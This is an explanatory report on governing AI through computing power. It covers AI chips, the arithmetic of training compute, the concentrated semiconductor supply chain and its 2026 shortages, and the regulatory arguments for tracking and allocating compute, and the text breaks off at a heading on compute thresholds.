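# Governing AI through computing power: the case for it, the case against it, and why governments study semiconductors

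## Computing power and AI chips explained

Compute governance is policy that shapes artificial intelligence (AI) by influencing who can make, buy, rent or use computing power, and on what terms. "Compute" is short for computing power, and refers to both the calculations used to train or run an AI system and the hardware that performs them. Governments took an interest because the most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Designing such a policy requires some engineering and arithmetic, because it has to specify which chips it covers and how much computing counts as a lot.

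### The three inputs to AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images or recordings that a system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that turn the data into a working system, including the system's design and training method. Compute is the processing power used to run those procedures. All three inputs depend on skilled people.

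The inputs to AI can partly replace one another. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute, and some impressive systems took relatively little compute to train. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the number used to train general models like OpenAI's GPT-4.

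For general-purpose systems, though, scale has mattered a great deal. Researchers have found "scaling laws" in many areas of AI, meaning that performance on the training task, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably as training compute increases. According to Heim and colleagues, the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years to 2024. *AI scaling*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes the result as consistently better performance.

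Compute, data and algorithms all matter to AI, but compute is a better target for policy because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. Data, algorithms and finished models are files. Anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. A chip sits in one building, somebody paid for it, and other customers can't use it while one customer is using all of it.

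### Training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. The computer runs a piece of data through the network, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. For a language model, the data consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the computer repeats the process over trillions of them. Developers then usually refine the model with further training on selected examples or on people's ratings of its answers.

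Inference means running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so one training run can support a very large amount of inference.

Training and inference use similar chips, but in different ways. A large training run is one job spread over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Inference consists of many separate jobs, each running on a few chips. Heim and colleagues note that chips serving customers need a steady flow of internet traffic, whereas a training run typically reads its data from storage on the site. A data-centre operator could therefore often tell which of the two a customer was doing without looking at the customer's files.

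### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which mostly consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. The first widely used AI chips were graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed to draw images on screens. Researchers applied them to neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and has become the usual standard of comparison. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend) also design their own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

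A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system. The chips could in principle be in different cities, but distant chips take longer to communicate, so operators usually put them together in a data centre, which is a building or group of buildings with the power, cooling and network links the chips need.

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 and its maximum power draw at 700 watts. The chips for a cluster of 16,000 therefore cost about $400 million and draw about 11 megawatts. The whole site needs roughly twice that much power because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. Clusters of this size are no longer large. In September 2024 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with the capacity of 100,000 H100s. By June 2025 a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle had reached the capacity of 300,000. Epoch AI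 finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

### Counting the compute in a training run

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A rule of thumb estimates the total number of FLOPs used to train a language model.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

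The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those the formula should count only the active ones. The formula covers only the main phase of training, so the computation for later refinement has to be added.

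Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for large training runs. No cluster sustains its peak speed, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips. A realistic rate for a large run is 40% of the peak. At that rate, 16,000 H100s, about the number Meta used, perform 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second.

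(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (6.3 × 10^18) ≈ 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks

A single H100 would have needed some 3,000 years. That gap is the reason frontier training takes place in large clusters and nowhere else.

Running the trained model, called inference, takes only the forward step, which uses about 2 FLOP per parameter, or roughly 810 billion FLOP per token. Llama would have to process about 47 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training did. With a hundred million users, that is an average of 470,000 tokens each.

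Developers often don't disclose how much compute a training run used. *Notable AI models*, Our World in Data's presentation of Epoch AI's database, explains that researchers then estimate it, for example from the hardware and how long the developer used it. An outsider who knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run can get a fair idea of the total without access to the model.

In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest such estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September. That is some 25 times the figure for Llama. A run of that size would take the 16,000-chip cluster nearly five years. A site with the capacity of 300,000 H100s could finish it in about 13 weeks at the same efficiency. Training compute for notable models has risen roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. However, about half of the notable models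 in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate.

### Rating a single chip

Export controls need a measure of the chip itself, whereas a FLOP count describes a training run. Raw speed is an awkward measure because it depends on the format of the numbers. A 16-bit number holds more detail than an 8-bit number and takes more work to multiply, so an H100 that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations. A legal limit on operations per second would have to specify the number format.

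The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gets round this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. For one H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figure gives the same answer, since halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for sale in China. It has about 15% of an H100's computing power in Epoch AI's data, or a TPP of about 2,400.

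TPP leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips, and this matters more as inference grows. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again. Slow memory therefore limits how quickly the model can answer, even if the chips do arithmetic fast. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, so the H20 is a much better chip for inference than its TPP suggests. The speed of the links between chips has a similar effect. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposed an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the count of operations.

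### How much AI compute the world has

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so the total has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the most complete estimate. It uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to count chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7, for instance, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most of the estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The count also includes delivered chips that may not be running yet, and it does not subtract retired ones.

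Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened in January 2026. In its work on chip smuggling, Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, a report for the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, cites Epoch AI figures for July 2026 showing that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That implies a total of about 44 million. This estimate is rough because it divides one rounded figure by another, but about 40 million is a reasonable working figure. If all that compute could run as one system at 40% of peak speed, it would repeat the training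 of Llama 3.1 405B in under 45 minutes.

New capacity is easy to confuse with total capacity when reporting growth. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

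Li's November 2026 estimate for total capacity is similar, at 2.6-fold growth in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The 4.6× figure in the title is for the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. It is higher because the index behind it also counts improvements in memory and chip-to-chip links. When total capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. A rule that applies only to new sales can therefore cover most of the world's AI compute fairly soon, and a rule introduced two years late will have missed little of the compute that will eventually exist.

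Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the best-known developers, together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

### What the policy lever covers

Governments have several tools for governing compute. Export controls ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to particular countries or companies, or require a license for them. Subsidies pay manufacturers to build chip factories at home. Public provision means that a government buys computing time or builds its own clusters for universities, start-ups or public bodies that could not afford the market price. Some AI laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute (for example, 10^26 operations) above which a developer has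 extra duties. Monitoring tracks where chips are and who uses them, through measures such as a chip register, reports from cloud companies about their largest customers, or a technical check on a chip's location. Some of these tools are long-standing practice, while others are only proposals.

There is much less agreement on what governments should use control over computing power for. Some people want it chiefly to regulate AI itself, wherever the developers are. In Washington, the debate has more often been about China, with some wanting to deny it advanced chips and others wanting to sell American chips as widely as possible. Allied governments and academic researchers worry about their own access, and sceptics doubt that controlling chips achieves much. These five views depend on disputed questions of fact: whether computing power still determines what an AI system can do, whether controls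 have slowed China and what their downsides have been, whether anyone can track a chip after it is sold or rented, and whether governments understand semiconductors well enough to predict the effects of their own rules.

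## How AI chips are made and who makes them

Making an AI chip takes companies in several countries. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips but owns none of the factories that make them. A Taiwanese company manufactures the processors, two South Korean companies and an American one supply the memory, and the machines and materials come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Some of these companies have no rivals, or only one or two, and a newcomer would need many years to match them.

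### Design

A chip starts as code that describes what its circuits should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout of transistors and the wiring between them. Transistors are the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion of them, too many for people to place by hand. The software also simulates the layout, because a mistake that engineers find only after manufacture can delay the chip by months.

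Three companies had about three-quarters of the market for electronic design automation (EDA) software in 2024: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. A rival would need help from the foundries, the companies that manufacture other companies' designs. Each foundry gives the EDA companies detailed data on how its transistors behave, and the EDA companies spend years adapting their software to each new manufacturing process.

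Chip design itself is easier to enter. Google and Amazon have started designing chips in the past dozen or so years, with help from specialists such as Broadcom and Marvell. A new designer's bigger problem is often that its customers have written so much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips.

### Lithography and the EUV machine

Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. A developing liquid then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed photoresist, which leaves a stencil for the next step. The smallest feature size depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus.

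smallest feature ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The 0.3 is roughly the best that chipmakers achieve in practice. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and an aperture of 1.35, which gives features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which gives features of about 12 nanometres even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with the older machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

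EUV light is hard to produce and handle. The machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. One pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb that light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

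Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for commercial use. Its Japanese competitors in older lithography, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. ASML and its partners began work on them in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used the machines for mass production around 2019. A newcomer would have to repeat most of those two decades of work and would need suppliers as specialised as Zeiss.

ASML can't expand quickly either. It sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, typically for around $200 million each. In July 2026 it announced an increase in EUV capacity for 2028, as an analyst noted on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It also sells a newer version, High-NA, whose numerical aperture of 0.55 lets it print features as small as about 7 nanometres. TSMC, the world's largest foundry, will not adopt High-NA until 2030, when it expects the technology to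 be mature and cheap enough, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its October 2026 earnings call.

### Fabrication

The wafer is a polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half the world's supply. Japanese companies also make most of the photoresist for EUV.

In a fab, or chip factory, machines lay down films sometimes only a few atoms thick, print a pattern, etch away the exposed material, add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. They repeat this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes more than a thousand steps and over three months. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead the market for machines other than those that print the pattern. Chipmakers rarely switch suppliers, because changing one machine can upset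 steps that engineers have spent years tuning to each other.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates fabrication. It had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for cars and televisions. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecasts only 44% for TSMC for the year, because his definition of the market also counts companies that manufacture their own designs. The share of advanced processors is a more useful figure for AI, and TSMC makes almost all of them, as Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

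TSMC's lead depends on more than having the newest process. Chipmakers name each generation after a length, such as 3nm or 2nm, although the name no longer matches any real dimension. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2nm products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC. Customers also need a high yield, meaning that a large share of the chips on each wafer work. A simple model estimates yield from the area of the chip and the number of defects per square centimetre.

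yield ≈ e^(−area × defect density)

The H100's processor measures 8.14 square centimetres, and about 60 fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of them would be flawless, or about 27 per wafer. With 0.3 defects, the yield would fall to 9%, or about five per wafer. The yield of a one-square-centimetre phone chip would fall only from 90% to 74%. These defect rates are illustrative, and designers can rescue many flawed chips by switching off the faulty parts. Still, AI processors are among the largest chips made, so an inexperienced foundry's higher defect rate reduces their yield more than that of almost any other chip.

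Low defect rates come from practice. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years, and five to seven for the company's next generation. Wei has an interest in saying so, but his claim is supported by the fact that Terafab, Elon Musk's well-funded project to build a chip factory, is in talks with TSMC. 张 reports that Wei will share a plant with Terafab only if TSMC runs it.

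### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens a processor's wait for data by sitting right beside it, with a very large number of wires connecting the two.

HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. The manufacturer thins the DRAM chips, drills thousands of microscopic holes through each one, fills the holes with metal to make vertical wires, and bonds eight, twelve or more chips together. A stack of HBM3E, the main type on sale in 2026, has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on a standard PC memory module. A base chip at the bottom controls the stack. In HBM4, the newest generation, the base chip is a processor-type chip made by a foundry, so SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, depends on TSMC for it.

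Stacking compounds small failure rates. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of stacks work, but at 97% per layer, only about 69% do.

Only three companies sell HBM in quantity. The table gives their revenue shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Company | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% | 25% |
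| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 10% |
| Others | – | – | 3% |

Samsung more than doubled its HBM share in a year, so the order among the three can change quickly. Joining them is much harder, because a new supplier has to master ordinary DRAM and then stacking before it can pass the chip designer's tests. Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, needed well over a year to get its twelve-layer HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. Even established makers have trouble with each new generation. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung was first to pass the tests for HBM4, while a problem synchronising signals delayed SK Hynix's mass production to the third quarter of 2026.

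### Advanced packaging

Ordinary circuit boards can't carry wires fine enough to connect a processor to HBM, so manufacturers join the chips into one module, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), uses an interposer, a thin layer that contains very fine wiring. TSMC places the processors and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer and connects them to it through tiny solder bumps. It then mounts the assembly on a larger base, the substrate, which connects to the circuit board. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, supplies the insulating film in most of these substrates.

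A packaging fault can waste a good processor and several good memory stacks, so customers care a great deal about a supplier's experience. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale or yield. Intel offers a competing method, EMIB-T, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full interposer. Specialist packaging companies such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do related work.

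Packages are also getting bigger, which takes more capacity even when the number of chips stays the same. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. 张 reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that size. A round 300-millimetre wafer fits about 60 interposers of the single-exposure size, but only about a dozen at five times the area and about three at fourteen times, with much of the wafer wasted around the edges. TSMC is therefore also developing a method that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

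### Servers, sale and rental

Manufacturers mount the finished modules on boards with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network equipment. Nvidia's larger systems link 72 of its GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack that draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as several dozen homes. Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble most AI servers, some of them in Mexico and the United States. The American companies Dell and Supermicro also sell them. Assembly is the easiest step to move or replace, since it needs skilled engineering but no machine that only one company can supply.

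The largest buyers are American cloud companies, which use some of the chips themselves and rent out the rest by the hour. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about three-fifths of the general cloud market in 2025. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave specialise in renting out AI chips. A newcomer needs money, electricity and, during a shortage, a place in the queue for chips.

### What limits output in 2026

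A finished AI chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest part limits output. Suppose that in one year the industry can make enough processors for 10 million AI chips, enough HBM for 8 million and enough packaging for 7 million. It will produce 7 million chips. If TSMC then expands packaging by 50%, output rises by only 14%, to 8 million, because memory becomes the limit.

The limit moves for this reason and because new designs need different amounts of each part. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that a single Nvidia processor could have 384 gigabytes by 2027. In 2023, TSMC blamed the shortage of Nvidia's chips on packaging. It has since expanded packaging greatly, and by March 2026 its target was 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, alongside 165,000 wafers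 of 3nm processors, according to Zeng.

Fabrication and packaging capacity are both still short. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC lacked capacity for its two newest processes and for packaging in the third quarter, and that Nvidia and Apple took most of what was available. In July, Wei had called packaging "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed Intel's competing method because it would let TSMC sell more processors. He said the bottleneck was sometimes in fabrication and sometimes in packaging, and that machines for testing finished chips had also run short. Power-management chips had run short too. They are cheap and use decades-old technology, but AI data centres need them in large numbers.

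Buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, so the true size of the shortage is hard to measure. Wei said each customer gives him an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Even if the chip factories catch up with demand, delays in building data centres and supplying them with power could become the next limit.

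Memory is the third shortage and has spread furthest beyond AI. HBM and ordinary DRAM come off the same production lines, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. A gigabyte of HBM3E uses roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each shift towards HBM reduces the world's total memory output. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of memory output in 2026. It also reports that OpenAI reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output.

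Memory prices have risen sharply. Analysts expected SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM to sell for 265% more in 2026 than in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80% of its third-quarter revenue, based on figures in Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Makers of phones, laptops and cars are paying more for memory, and CSIS reports that Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20%. The largest AI companies can afford the higher prices and have long-term contracts.

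By contrast, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) finds that the average price of HBM dipped in 2026 and will rise sharply in 2027 as HBM4 takes over. Ordinary memory has therefore become unusually attractive to manufacturers, and SK Hynix moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM when HBM4 ran late. AI companies will probably have to pay more to keep production lines on HBM. The evidence suggests that TSMC's supply of processors and packaging limits the number of AI chips in 2026 more than memory does, while other industries bear most of the memory shortage.

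Forecasts of how long the memory shortage will last differ by years. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to build, according to CSIS. SK Hynix expects shortages through 2030, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that Samsung also sees no quick end. Sellers benefit when customers believe such forecasts and sign long contracts, but customers have already committed to more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, which is some evidence that the shortage will last. Some investors fear an oversupply by 2028, as Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since the middle of the year. The memory industry has gone through many cycles of shortage and collapse. Manufacturers remember the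 collapses and are wary of building too much, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and their caution prolongs the shortages.

### Why the concentration matters to governments

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought this supply chain to policymakers' attention. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued in *AI Chips* (2020) that advanced AI depends on leading-edge chips, and that only the United States and a few allied democracies could supply them. A 2021 CSET study, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, estimated that American companies added 39% of the value in the global chip industry, companies in allied countries and Taiwan 53%, and Chinese companies 6%. In 2023 CSIS mapped the steps by country and stressed how many are in East Asia. These studies covered chips of all kinds. The supply of AI chips in 2026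 is more concentrated, with one supplier of EUV machines, one dominant foundry and three makers of HBM.

A government that wants to influence AI can therefore act on a few companies instead of thousands of developers. Sastry and colleagues list this concentration as one of the main reasons compute is a practical target for policy. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, because so few plants are involved, an international agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, or stop production. They also judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty.

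Those are serious omissions, because the important companies answer to different governments. The United States can't command ASML or SK Hynix as it can Nvidia, although American parts in their products give it some legal power over them. Each government also has to consider its own economy. Ganglani reports that South Korea's exports passed $800 billion in the first nine months of 2026, largely because of AI, and that the country's central bank estimates a cut in spending by American technology companies could cost it up to $100 billion in exports.

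Concentration also means one event can interrupt the supply for everyone. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has rehearsed blockading. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, gas plants generate close to half its electricity, and its gas reserves would last less than two weeks. Chip factories need constant power, so a blockade could stop them without physically damaging them.

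Earthquakes have so far been a smaller problem. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. Another earthquake in January 2025 cost the company about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers. A stronger earthquake near its main sites could do far more harm, since replacement EUV machines would have to come from ASML's limited output.

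If Taiwan's factories stopped, the AI chips already in data centres would keep working, but the world's stock of AI compute would grow more slowly. The effect would be felt quickly because that stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. Based on Wei's estimate of how long it takes to develop a new process and build its factories, a country starting from nothing would need at least five years to replace the lost production. Samsung and Intel could help sooner, but neither has TSMC's capacity.

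A supplier's government can deliberately disrupt supply. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers use, including EUV photoresist. Samsung and SK Hynix found other sources and kept their factories running, but South Korea then spent years trying to reduce its dependence on Japan. Photoresist was relatively easy to get elsewhere because Japanese companies also made some of it in Belgium, whereas only one country makes EUV machines.

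TSMC is spreading its production beyond Taiwan, partly with government support. It plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, where its second factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, 张 reports. Taiwan will remain the centre of production, however, because TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six elsewhere. Factories abroad also don't end the dependence on Taiwan by themselves. When TSMC made the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

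## The regulatory case for governing AI through chips

Government rules to make AI safer are hard to enforce because a great many organisations use AI, and most of what they do with it leaves no outward sign. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) proposed hardware as part of the answer. At the time, companies and professional bodies were writing ethical principles for AI, and Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people gained access to the technology. Chips looked more promising to Hwang because their production is more centralised than that of software or data, easier to monitor, and harder to move out of a regulator's reach.

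Hwang warned that this might not last. New techniques could reduce the computing power that AI needs, and worries about access to chips might push researchers to find them. One candidate was transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another. So far, transfer learning has instead increased the need for computing power, because developers now train one very large general model and adapt it to many tasks. Each adaptation takes little computing power, but the original training run takes an enormous amount.

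### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues turned Hwang's suggestion into a full argument in February 2024. They say compute is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters are detectable because a company that builds one needs permits and a grid connection, and the building shows up on satellite images. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. The largest AI sites now draw several times that much power, which makes them even easier to detect. But a determined government could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show whether the computers inside are running AI or ordinary business software.

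Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the owner notices. By contrast, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also easy to quantify, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Skilled researchers matter to AI too, but there is no good way to measure how much talent a company has. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

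Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, including the concentration of its supply chain, but don't rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any of them.

These properties make compute practical to regulate, but they don't show that governments need to regulate the development of AI. Most product regulation deals with sale and use. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why that isn't enough for the most capable models. First, a copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, and thieves can steal it or its developer can publish it, so a regulator can't expect to find every user. Second, even a single use may cause great harm, such as when someone gets a model to design a dangerous virus. Some risks could also arise within the developer before it releases anything.

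### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can give governments three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Most developers rent their chips, so one way to find out is to make cloud companies identify their largest customers and report how much compute they use. The companies already track usage because they charge by the chip-hour. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations per hour, so a customer would need at least 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, or half that with 8-bit numbers. A cloud company that sold a customer one million chip-hours can therefore rule out a training run of that size on its chips without looking at the customer's files. But a customer could split the work between several companies, so someone would have to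 combine their reports.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. A government could give computing time to researchers working on defences against cyberattacks or disease, so that the defences are ready before the threats arrive. A more drastic proposal is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most new AI chips at the market price, then sell or lease them at a pace that depended on how well safety measures were keeping up. In one example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and holds back half of the chips that customers have ordered. The stock of chips in use has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. Holding back half of the new chips would cut that to 1.8-fold, so this version would slow AI development without stopping it. The reserve would also be expensive, because chips lose value in storage as better ones come out.

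Enforcement means preventing violations of the rules or responding to them. A cloud company could require a developer to submit the results of a safety audit before renting a very large cluster, and cut off access if the developer later broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues want the law to set these conditions, because cloud companies make money from renting chips and so have a reason to be lenient. More speculative proposals involve building the limits into the chips themselves.

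The paper's authors disagree about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, and they acknowledge that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A month later, three of them took a narrower position in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). They would exempt small-scale computing and keep compute controls for cases where acting in advance is justified, such as harms too large for anyone to compensate the victims. For most other problems with AI, they think penalties after the fact are likely to be appropriate.

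### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, which governments have monitored for decades. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to increase the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be made into a bomb. AI training is likewise an expensive industrial process whose product may be useful or dangerous, depending partly on how far the process goes.

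The comparison works well for record-keeping. National authorities and the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material from the mine onwards, using serial numbers, inspections and remote monitoring. They pay particular attention to enrichment capacity because it determines "breakout time", the minimum time a country would need to make enough material for one weapon. A regulator who knows the size of a computing cluster can do a similar calculation to estimate roughly how much warning to expect. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 16,000 H100s would take about six months to perform 10^26 operations, while a site with the capacity of 300,000 H100s would take about ten days.

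The supply of chips is also more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Only ASML makes EUV machines, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, tries to control.

In other ways compute is harder to control than uranium. Uranium's radioactivity helps border guards find it and inspectors identify it, but a smuggled chip looks like other electronics. Physics also determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve.

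The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. The design of a nuclear weapon is little use without enriched uranium, but someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without repeating the training. Controls on large clusters can therefore help prevent someone from training a dangerous model, but they do much less once copies are in circulation.

The nuclear record is encouraging but mixed. No terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon and few countries have built one, although illegal supply networks helped North Korea do so. Governments built the system of nuclear controls over decades, often in response to crises. This history is good evidence that countries can track a dangerous industrial input, but weaker evidence that they would agree to do so before anything has gone wrong.

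### Compute thresholds in law

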